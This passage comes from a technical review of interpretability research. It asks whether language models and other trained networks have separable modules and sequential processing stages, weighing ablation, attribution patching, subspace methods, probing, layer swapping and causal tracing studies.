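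Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was strongly positive or strongly negative. The frequency penalty was supposed to prevent this. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this penalty or any of the other terms is the best choice.

Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and they assume that typical networks are modular in this sense. This condition is much weaker than Simon's, because two pieces can be important on different inputs and still interact strongly whenever both are in use. The VPD objective has no term that penalises such interaction. A single piece is also not a module in the usual sense, since it belongs to one matrix and does a very small job. They developed a way to cluster pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because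 most pieces made sense individually. VPD may have found better units than neurons and heads, but it is not yet known whether those units form larger, largely independent groups.

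## Selective damage in language models and other trained networks

The clusters that researchers find in a network's weights rarely match anything a person would call a function. Researchers can also look for modules by starting from a division that already has support in another field. Many cognitive neuroscientists hold that the human brain has separate networks of regions for language, for formal problems such as arithmetic and code, for reasoning about other people's minds, and for reasoning about physical objects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models divide their work along the same lines, and that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

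Researchers are interested partly in why brains dedicate a small set of neurons to each kind of task. Brain activity uses about 20% of the body's energy, so this division might save energy. Training a language model involves no penalty for active neurons, so if language models have the same modules, saving energy cannot be the only reason for them.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The experiment is close to an ideal version of the neuropsychologists' method because Han and colleagues could choose every lesion and test the same model on every task after each one. Each task consists of minimal pairs made up of an original problem and an alternative with a different answer.

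| Domain | Number of tasks | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses… (stand) | The actress… (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = (3) | 130 − 129 = (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Light on rough charcoal (absorbs) | Light on a shiny steel blade (reflects) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) | Ali lost the competition (sad) |

The researchers used six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each model, they kept only the pairs on which it answered both versions correctly, and only the tasks on which it did so at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time.

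They then scored every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer, measuring performance by the difference between the two answers' logits. They used attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two versions by the gradient of the performance measure with respect to that neuron's activation. A neuron scores high if it responds differently to the two versions and the logit difference is sensitive to its activation. They summed the scores over all of a task's pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

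The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

For the ablations, Han and colleagues selected neurons on one task and tested the model on another. To test subtraction neurons on verb agreement, for example, they would give the model "The actresses" but set those neurons to the values they have for "The actress". If the neurons matter for agreement, the model should then tend towards the singular "stands". They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

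| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on its own tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss when other domains' neurons were ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

All six models showed the pattern. For language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, it is symmetric, as in a double dissociation, and the losses in the last two columns are both small. For social reasoning, the ablation differences are in the same direction but are not statistically significant.

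The averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain. Counting the four domains equally would reduce the average loss from 25.9 points to 19.1. Some of the formal reasoning tasks are also very similar. Eight of them cover four kinds of arithmetic problem, each written once in symbols and once in words, and these can be expected to share neurons.

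Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels. The resulting groups agreed well with the four domains, scoring 0.78 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the researchers had set the number of groups to four, the result supports the borders between the domains but not the number of domains.

### What a minimal pair leaves out

The attribution score is based on the difference between a neuron's activations on the two versions, so a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero no matter how much the model's output depends on it. Patching missed *b* for the same reason in the toy network with output 3*a* + *b*. The consequences are more serious here because the neurons whose activations stay the same within every pair are the ones that several tasks are likely to share.

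Suppose a network computes *s* × *a* on addition problems and *s* × *b* on grammar problems, where the neuron *s* always equals 2. On the addition pair, *a* changes from 3 to 1, and on the grammar pair, *b* also changes from 3 to 1.

| | *a* | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on addition | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score on grammar | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Loss on addition from zeroing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Loss on grammar from zeroing | 0 | 6 | 6 |

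A researcher who selects the highest-scoring neuron for each task will get *a* and *b*. The two sets don't overlap, and ablating either neuron ruins one task and spares the other. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though every answer on both tasks depends on *s*.

Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using mean and zero ablation on the same neurons as before. These methods would disturb a neuron like *s*, but only if it were among those neurons. The table gives the loss on the domain's own tasks, then the loss on other domains' tasks.

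| Domain | Patching | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses are much smaller than those from patching, but they remain selective, which is evidence that the chosen neurons are not general-purpose. Han and colleagues expected the smaller losses, since patching removes information and also inserts activations that point to the wrong answer. The headline figure of 25.9 points therefore measures how strongly these neurons can push the model towards the wrong answer, and is weaker evidence of how badly the model does without them.

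Without minimal pairs, the selection would fill up with neurons that respond to English text or the format of the question, and we would learn very little from the overlap between any two tasks. With them, the method finds the neurons that carry the decisive difference, such as whether the subject is plural or whether Ali won. These are largely different neurons in different domains, which is a substantial finding. But Han and colleagues also claim that tasks from different domains rely on largely distinct sets of neurons, and the method can't establish that because it cannot detect one important kind of shared neuron.

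### How separate the neurons are

An overlap of 12.9% is low for tasks that are supposed to belong to one module. If two tasks have 2,000 selected neurons each, they share about 457 at that overlap, so more than three quarters of the neurons selected for each task are not selected for the other. Two language tasks with the average overlap for their domain share about 18% of their selected neurons.

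Two tasks from different domains would share about 117 neurons, or 6%, compared with two if the selections were random. The random baseline should be somewhat higher than two, because the selected neurons are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Even so, tasks from different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance, and they count as separate only in comparison with tasks from the same domain.

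The contrast also fades as the selection widens. In the table, the losses come from Qwen2.5-32B and the overlaps from all six models.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

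Han and colleagues point out that larger sets drawn from the same pool will overlap more. That explains only part of the change, because random selections of 5% would have an overlap of about 2.6%, a quarter of the observed 10.2%. They also suggest that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking and that lower-ranked ones serve more tasks. This seems right, and it means that "modular" describes the top of the ranking much better than the rest. A researcher who had started with the top 5% would have found that tasks in different domains share almost as many neurons as tasks in the same domain.

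The choice of units also matters. Han and colleagues scored MLP neurons only at the last position and did not score attention heads. In a transformer, only the heads can bring information to that position from earlier positions, and the known part of the indirect-object circuit consists entirely of heads. The experiment therefore could not show whether all four domains used the same heads to collect the relevant words. This is a practical concern because in Li and Subramani's models, circuits of single neurons also had selective effects, but circuits of heads and MLP blocks had almost no selective effects.

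Han and colleagues also did not measure how strongly the groups of neurons affect one another, which Simon's definition of a nearly decomposable system depends on. They suggest this as future work and expect that the language neurons pass information to the reasoning neurons.

### What the controls answer

Han and colleagues tested whether the four domains could be recovered from the prompts alone, since physical problems mention objects and materials while social ones mention people and feelings. They clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best measure, which used a network trained to detect whether sentences have similar meanings, scored 0.39 on the agreement index, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. The simplest, based on shared vocabulary, scored 0.12.

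They also asked whether belonging to the same domain predicts overlap after controlling for prompt similarity, and it does with all four measures. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of them but only 0.14 with the sentence network, so similarity of meaning may explain much of the pattern, though not all of it.

These comparisons cover only the prompts, not the answers. At the last position before the answer, some neurons may do little more than promote particular words. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number and several social tasks end in an emotion, so tasks in the same domain might share neurons because their answers are similar, even if they share no reasoning. Matching the answers across domains would test this.

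As another control, Han and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal pairs, 5% of the physical pairs and 9% of the social pairs. The difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was much smaller than in the large models, and it nearly vanished when they left out the language tasks. So the procedure does not automatically produce four groups in every network that reads these prompts.

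The comparison doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. GPT-2 small failed because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a problem, so it hardly detected the difference on which every score depends. It is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models. A large model that detected the difference and still answered wrongly would be a more informative control, and so would a copy with randomised weights.

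Han and colleagues compare the brain and the language model to birds and bats, which evolved wings independently. If two very different processes produce the same design, the design probably suits the problem. They suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, both when the model runs and when it learns. This is plausible, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so the model is less independent of the brain than bat wings are of bird wings. The comparison also depends on assigning each task to the right brain network, and Han and colleagues say that many of the tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner.

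### Looking for a language network

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had already looked for such divisions in 2025 with a "localizer", a method neuroscientists use on people. It compares activity in two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of non-words, and marks the places that respond more to the first. Ablating the units it marked in language models seriously impaired performance on language tasks. According to Han and colleagues, the results for reasoning were mixed.

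Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up in 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds require the reader to track a representation that no longer fits the facts, but only the first involves a mind. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most and, for comparison, the 1% that responded least and a random 1%.

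Zeroing the most responsive units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than zeroing the others. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the least responsive units reduced accuracy the most. On all three tests of social reasoning, zeroing the units chosen for mathematics reduced accuracy more than zeroing those chosen for social reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method may not identify units with a causal role, and suspect that their stories and arithmetic problems covered too little of either ability.

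Differences in method may explain why Jamaa and colleagues failed where Han and colleagues succeeded. A localizer selects units by what they respond to, while attribution also takes into account how much each neuron affects the answer. Lange and colleagues had found in small networks that grouping neurons by their causes and grouping them by their effects give quite different results, so a set chosen by response alone might well have no special effect on behaviour. The tests also differed. Jamaa and colleagues had the models write out answers to long stories and mathematics problems, while Han and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared answers to short ones.

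Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used circuits instead. They use "formal competence" to mean getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings, and "functional competence" to mean using language for tasks that also need reasoning, knowledge of the world or an understanding of other people. They found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five language models, treating heads and MLPs as the components, and compared the circuits in two ways.

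Comparing the circuits by overlap revealed no language module. Circuits for formal tasks shared little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also shared little with one another. In the human brain, by contrast, the language network responds similarly to grammar and word meaning. Researchers also measured cross-task faithfulness by running the circuit for one task on a different task. This measure did show a division, since formal and functional circuits each did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

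Rai and colleagues' results also showed that overlap is a poor guide to what a circuit can do, which supports giving more weight to the second comparison. Doing so does not remove the blind spot, because Hanna and colleagues also use minimal pairs. When they run a circuit, everything outside it keeps its value from the altered input, so any part of the network that behaves identically on both inputs keeps working even if it is left out of the circuit.

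Han and colleagues object that "functional" covers several abilities that are separate in the brain. They may have found a clearer separation because they divided these abilities more finely, or because they studied single neurons, which can be specialised inside a head or MLP block that many tasks share. Hanna and colleagues take no position on the brain. They note that some neuroscientists think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on scanner data, and that others doubt whether formal and functional language can be separated at all. If those critics are right, a language model with four separate modules would not match the brain's organisation.

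### Modules that no single neuron reveals

The experiments described so far all ablated whole neurons or larger components. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this method can miss real modules as well as suggest false ones. It can miss them because a network may keep two computations in separate subspaces even though every neuron takes part in both.

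Suppose one computation uses a quantity *x*, another uses *y*, and the network has two neurons with activations *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Ablating either neuron damages both computations. But half the sum of the activations is *x*, and half their difference is *y*, so a researcher can remove just one of the quantities by ablating the sum or the difference instead of a single neuron.

Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity by how much a researcher has to transform the activations before the computations come apart. They multiply the activation vector *h* by a matrix *Q* and cut the result into three blocks:

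Q h = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The block z_A is for task A, z_B is for task B, and the residual z_res holds everything else. In unit modularity, *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so each task has its own neurons. In orthogonal modularity, *Q* may rotate the space, as in the example with *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. In linear modularity, *Q* may also stretch and skew the space, within a limit. For example, if the two activations were *x* + *y* and *y*, no rotation would separate *x* from *y*, because the directions for *x* and *y* are not at right angles. Subtracting the second activation from the first would separate them. Each level includes the ones before it.

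They tested this on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their state from one step to the next. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 simple tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had found that whether neurons in such networks specialised in particular tasks depended on the function applied to each neuron's input. Many specialised with softplus, which is close to zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, but not with tanh, which squeezes every value between −1 and 1. The tanh networks therefore seemed to lack modules.

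Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that share no computation. The network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus in one task and report which of two stimuli is stronger in the other. They trained *Q* so that a simple readout from each block could do the corresponding task. Then they ran the network on 500 new trials of each task, setting one block to zero at every step and transforming the rest back into ordinary activations.

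They summarise the outcome in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger collateral loss)

If removing z_A lowers the score on task A by 60 points and on task B by 5, and removing z_B lowers the score on task B by 50 points and on task A by 10, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. An index of zero means that the larger unintended drop equals the smaller intended drop.

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
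|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit figures come from sorting the neurons by how much their activity varies in each task. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. So a researcher who ablates neurons would conclude that the tanh network has no separate parts for these tasks, while one who ablates subspaces would find a fairly clear separation. (The slight drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must come from the search, since a linear map can do anything a rotation can.)

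### Separation by construction

Saha and colleagues defined the two blocks as separate sets of coordinates, but that doesn't show that the network uses them separately. For a similar reason, Sutter and colleagues could match any algorithm to almost any network once they allowed a powerful enough map. Ablation on new trials tests whether the network uses the two blocks separately, and training *Q* does not guarantee the result. *Q* is trained to make each block sufficient for its task, but that objective doesn't require the network to fail at the task when the block is removed, or to keep doing the other task.

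The method failed, as it should, when one task included the whole of another or the two shared their core computation. The index then never rose above about 0.05 in either kind of network, even with the best settings. In a different set of ten tanh networks, which had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the linear maps gave an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching gave 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01.

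Some of Saha and colleagues' choices still favour a high score. During training, they regularly estimated how well each version of *Q* dissociated the tasks and kept the best one. The score of 0.47 is also the highest across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried for linear maps, and it comes from a single pair of tasks. It probably overstates the separation in the tanh network a little, but the controls make the separation itself hard to dismiss.

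The motion and colour networks also show what Han and colleagues' design could not. The table gives accuracy, with guessing at about 50%.

| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

In the first three rows, the two parts look like separate modules. The last row shows that both judgements also depend on something in the residual, which is what remains after the two parts are selected. Saha and colleagues found this by ablating the residual, and they describe what it contributes as shared or redundant information. Nobody has reported the equivalent test for Han and colleagues' four domains.

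The evidence is weaker for vision and language models. Saha and colleagues trained *Q* on pairs of inputs that match in only one respect, such as meaning or grammatical structure. One block had to place sentences with the same meaning close together, and the other had to do this for sentences with the same structure. They acknowledge that this objective ensures geometric separation by construction. They then tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its meaning in the first block and its structure in the second.

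In GPT-2 XL, the syntactic block had an advantage of 0.95 over the semantic block at finding sentences with the same structure, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the other block found none. The semantic block had an advantage of 0.79 at matching sentences by meaning. Reordering neurons gave no advantage. In an image model, the same method separated what a picture shows from its artistic style, and it failed when the researchers shuffled the labels. The information therefore lies in directions that span multiple neurons.

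But retrieval does not show that the model uses these blocks separately. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate under ablation, yet they did not remove the syntactic block from a language model to see whether its grammar got worse. They list such behavioural tests as a natural next step, and results from their own motion and colour networks show why these tests matter. In each network, a standard method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well and another that did so for colour, but deleting either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

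If some brains are organised like the tanh network, lesion studies could never have shown it, because an injury removes neurons rather than directions that span many neurons. Researchers with full access to an artificial network can remove either neurons or directions. To find the directions, though, Saha and colleagues first had to specify the two functions they wanted to separate, as the neuropsychologists did when they chose irregular words and non-words.

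## Stages: layers said to work in sequence

Most of the neurons that Han and colleagues selected were in the same middle and late layers, whatever the domain. Researchers often explain such patterns by saying that a network works in stages. Layers that run one after another are not necessarily stages, because they could all do the same kind of work. Even then, measurements at layer 5 and layer 25 would usually differ, because every layer receives the output of the earlier ones.

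### What a stage claim requires

To show that a network works in stages, researchers need more evidence than a difference between early and late layers. The steps should come in the same order on different inputs, and the change from one step to the next should be sharper than the gradual change between layers. Researchers should also be able to alter one step without altering how the others work.

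The last requirement comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg, who in the 1960s timed people as they decided whether a digit was on a list they had memorised. In an invented example, blurring the digit adds 60 milliseconds to the response time and lengthening the list adds 100. If people first identify the digit and then search the list, and each change slows only one of these steps, both changes together should add 160 milliseconds. If together they add 220, the two changes probably affect a common step.

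A transformer runs the same number of layers on every token, so timing it would reveal nothing about its stages. Researchers can instead try to change the result of one step and check that later steps process the new result normally, as they did when they replaced Texas with California in the Dallas example. Ablating an early step is a poor test because it leaves the later steps without sensible input.

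Evidence for stages can easily be circular. According to an influential model, people naming a picture first choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, object that researchers use the same speech errors to define the two stages and to prove that they are separate, and that the computer models used to confirm the theory have both stages built in. They therefore damaged LLaVA, a model that can name pictures but has no step for assembling sounds, and compared its errors with those of 88 patients. For six of eight response categories, including errors of meaning, the model and the patients tended to have trouble with the same pictures (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). The correlation was not significant for the other two categories, which should depend on sounds.

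The researchers had predicted this for both categories, which makes the result more convincing. But a third category based on sound, nonwords related to the target, did match, so the border is less clear than the theory implies. The study is evidence about stages in people, not in LLaVA.

### A language pipeline in BERT

Older language software often passed a sentence through a series of separate programs. One labelled the parts of speech, another worked out the grammar, and later ones identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) concluded in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT had learned to do these jobs in the same order.

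They left BERT's weights unchanged and trained probes for eight such tasks. For each task they trained a series of probes, where probe ℓ could use every layer up to layer ℓ. The gain from layer ℓ, written Δ_ℓ, is how much better probe ℓ scores than probe ℓ − 1. They summarised each task by its expected layer:

E = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. In the 12-layer version, the tasks came in roughly the same order and at similar relative depths.

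Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object to the way this average treats layer numbers. Suppose one task gains 8 points from layer 1 and 2 from layer 3, so its expected layer is 1.4. Another gains 6 points from layer 1 and 4 from layer 20, so its expected layer is 8.6. The second task seems to belong much deeper, yet both gain most from layer 1. Similarly, in BERT the largest gain for every task came in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first layer.

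Expected layer correlated strongly with the order of the classical pipeline (r = 0.93). But so did a measure of how unevenly a task's gains were spread over the layers (r = −0.87), which suggests that tasks later in the pipeline may be spread over more layers instead of being done later. Tenney and colleagues also used a measure based on how heavily a probe with access to all the layers relied on each one, but its correlation with the pipeline order was only 0.32 and not statistically significant. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, grammatical and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

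Another limitation, which Tenney and colleagues acknowledge, is that the probes show that information is present at a layer but not whether the network uses it there.

### Orders that exist only on average

Even a reliable average order need not be the order in which the network handles any particular sentence. Suppose that the probes settle on the right answer at these layers:

| | Part of speech | Semantic role |
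|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sentence 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Sentence 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

On average, the part of speech comes first, but in two of the three sentences it comes second. Averaging can also hide a boundary. If each sentence has an abrupt change at a different layer, the average will change gradually.

Tenney and colleagues found sentences that departed from the average order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". The classical pipeline would have determined the type of name before the semantic role.

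Niu and colleagues measured such variation with a probe that can rely on different layers and words for each sentence. They trained it on ten tasks with 20 random starting points. The probe relied on lower layers for surface tasks, such as judging a sentence's length, than for the rest, but the order of grammatical and semantic tasks hardly matched the pipeline (a rank correlation of 0.13). The most important layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of between 0.6 and 2.4 layers depending on the task. For one task, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one random starting point and 0.8 with another.

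These results show that an average from one probe is weak evidence of a fixed sequence, but they do not directly refute the original order, because most of the tasks differed from the original eight. When predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, the probe relied on prepositions at about layer 3 and nouns at about layer 7, although a pipeline would process these parts of speech together.

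### Four proposed stages

Later researchers intervened on whole layers as well as probing them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers one at a time and swapped neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The altered models typically kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, however, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. From these results and several other measurements, they proposed four stages:

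| Stage | Proposed work | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage from deletion |
| Feature engineering | Build up features from the context | Probes improve, but the prediction barely does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
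| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Researchers tracked the prediction with the logit lens, which applies the network's output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The result was far from the final prediction until about the middle of the network.

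Independent evidence supports some of the functions proposed for the stages. Attention heads in early layers gather the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) detects aspects of this process from the model's weights, without running it. The borders between stages are much less certain. The share of attention that goes to nearby tokens declines gradually, and promoting neurons appear around the midpoint but are most numerous about 85% of the way through, so neither marks a clean break. Lad and colleagues themselves describe the borders as fuzzy and say that several stages can operate at once. They also warn that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

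The name of the last stage is also questionable. In some Pythia models, the final layers made the logit-lens prediction less certain instead of sharpening it. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found the same tendency in almost all the models they studied. They also describe a rival proposal with three stages (mixing, compression and refinement) and another in which early layers predict common tokens and later ones refine the prediction. These proposals may differ because they emphasise different measurements, in which case the number of stages depends on what researchers choose to measure.

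### Why layers can change places

A network that tolerates swapped layers may seem to have no sequence at all. To see what such a swap tests, take two neighbouring layers that add f and g to the stream. If the stream starts at x, the two orders produce

f first: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

g first: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

If g depends little on what f added, then g(x + f(x)) is close to g(x). If f likewise depends little on what g added, the output in either order is close to x + f(x) + g(x), so swapping the layers barely changes it. Robustness to swapping therefore usually suggests that neighbouring layers depend only weakly on each other.

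Swapping two layers can leave the output unchanged even when the layers depend on each other. Suppose x is 10, f adds 10% of whatever it receives, and g adds 20%. The stream goes from 10 to 11 to 13.2 if f runs first, and from 10 to 12 to 13.2 if g does. Running both layers on the original 10 and adding 1 from f and 2 from g gives only 13, so running layers in parallel can detect a dependence that swapping misses.

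Being able to swap two layers without harm also doesn't show where one stage ends and another begins. Layers 10 and 11 might belong to different stages and still be safe to swap if layer 11 mainly uses what layer 6 wrote. Two layers in the same stage might also work only in their original order. Lad and colleagues' evidence supports their inference that some operations are interchangeable better than it supports the stronger claim that there are four stages.

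In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compare a transformer's middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding some strokes or leaving it alone. Working mainly with the 32-layer version of the language model Llama 2, they skipped a block of middle layers, reversed its order, shuffled it, ran its layers in parallel, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer.

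Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer did by far the most damage, even more than skipping them, so the middle layers do not all do the same thing. Shuffling them did much less harm. Reversing, running in parallel and skipping the layers were each more harmful than shuffling, in increasing order. Running the layers in parallel worked better when the researchers fed the combined output back into the same layers several times. The middle layers therefore seem to use one another's output without needing to receive it in a fixed order.

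Rearranging the layers hurt performance most on mathematics and abstract reasoning, and running them in parallel was especially harmful for mathematical word problems. In one problem, the altered model set up the right calculation but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. This suggests that arithmetic requires some successive steps within a single pass through the network, even if many other tasks do not.

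Sun and colleagues also compared the activations of different layers and found distinct groups at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. The borders between these groups may be real, since they roughly match the places where skipping a layer becomes harmful. But the middle group contains most of the layers, including nearly all of those that other researchers have divided into several stages.

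### Whether models use their depth for successive steps

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested directly how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They skipped a layer *s* and measured how much this changed what each later layer ℓ added to the stream:

effect = ‖a_ℓ − a′_ℓ‖ / ‖a_ℓ‖

Here a_ℓ is the layer's normal contribution and a′_ℓ is its contribution without layer *s*. If a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) without layer *s*, the difference has length 3 and the effect is 0.6. They recorded the largest effect across tokens and prompts so that even an occasional dependence would count.

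In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half had little effect on one another. Skipping them changed the prediction of the current token but had almost no effect on predictions of later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Near the midpoint, layers also began to change the residual stream much less and to strengthen what was already there instead of erasing it, and the logit lens's predictions started to approach the final prediction.

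Several different measurements therefore change at roughly the same depth, which is better evidence for a boundary than any one of Lad and colleagues' curves. Together they support dividing the network into a first half that gathers and combines information and a second half that refines the current prediction. But the second half doesn't look like a series of steps, because its layers hardly build on each other. The main results come from only ten mathematical word problems, though checks on other Llama and Qwen models support them.

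If a network solves a problem in successive steps, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in questions with more links or in harder mathematics. They also predicted the activations of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one. Each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the small one. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers, much as Tenney and colleagues saw in the two versions of BERT. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) also reports that models underuse their depth across different sizes, types of training and tasks.

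Curth and colleagues partly disagree. They suspect that the earlier studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens, so they used family stories in which the model must supply a single word. One story says that Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother, and the model must work out that Juan is Kenneth's grandson. Each story has two to ten links.

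In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer first appeared in the logit lens's output several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Patching experiments indicated that models generally began to move information between words at earlier layers when the story was longer. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth. The two studies are compatible if models usually do much the same work at a given depth but can adjust it somewhat.

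Further training on the stories changed the apparent stages. When the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models began combining family relations in the earliest layers and used more layers for harder stories. When the researchers made only limited changes to the attention weights, the early detokenization phase remained. So the architecture doesn't require a model to use its first layers only for assembling words. Models may use them that way because they have to handle language in general, since the fully retrained models lost that ability. The fully retrained models also did worse on stories longer than those they were trained on, while the models with limited changes did well.

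*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements of layers. Layers can build on one another, each move the residual stream a little further along a smooth path, or make similar estimates whose errors average out. Only the first arrangement is a sequence of distinct steps, but the other two could also improve predictions as a network gets deeper.

Stage boundaries may also depend on the architecture. *DepthBench* (2026) compares several ways of connecting layers and finds that the first few layers matter in almost all of them. These layers can dominate a score for the whole network and hide differences in later layers. In two newer designs, the representations change much less smoothly with depth, so a boundary found in an ordinary transformer may not exist in other models.

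### Facts in the middle layers

Recalling a fact is a difficult case for stage claims because researchers seemed to have located the step and confirmed the location by changing it. Given "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", a language model should continue with "France". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find where the model retrieves such facts:

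1. Run the prompt normally and store the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, here "Emmanuel Macron", so that the model tends to lose the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring some of the stored activations each time, and measure how far the right answer recovers.

Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts about the subject and that later attention heads carry those facts to the end of the prompt.

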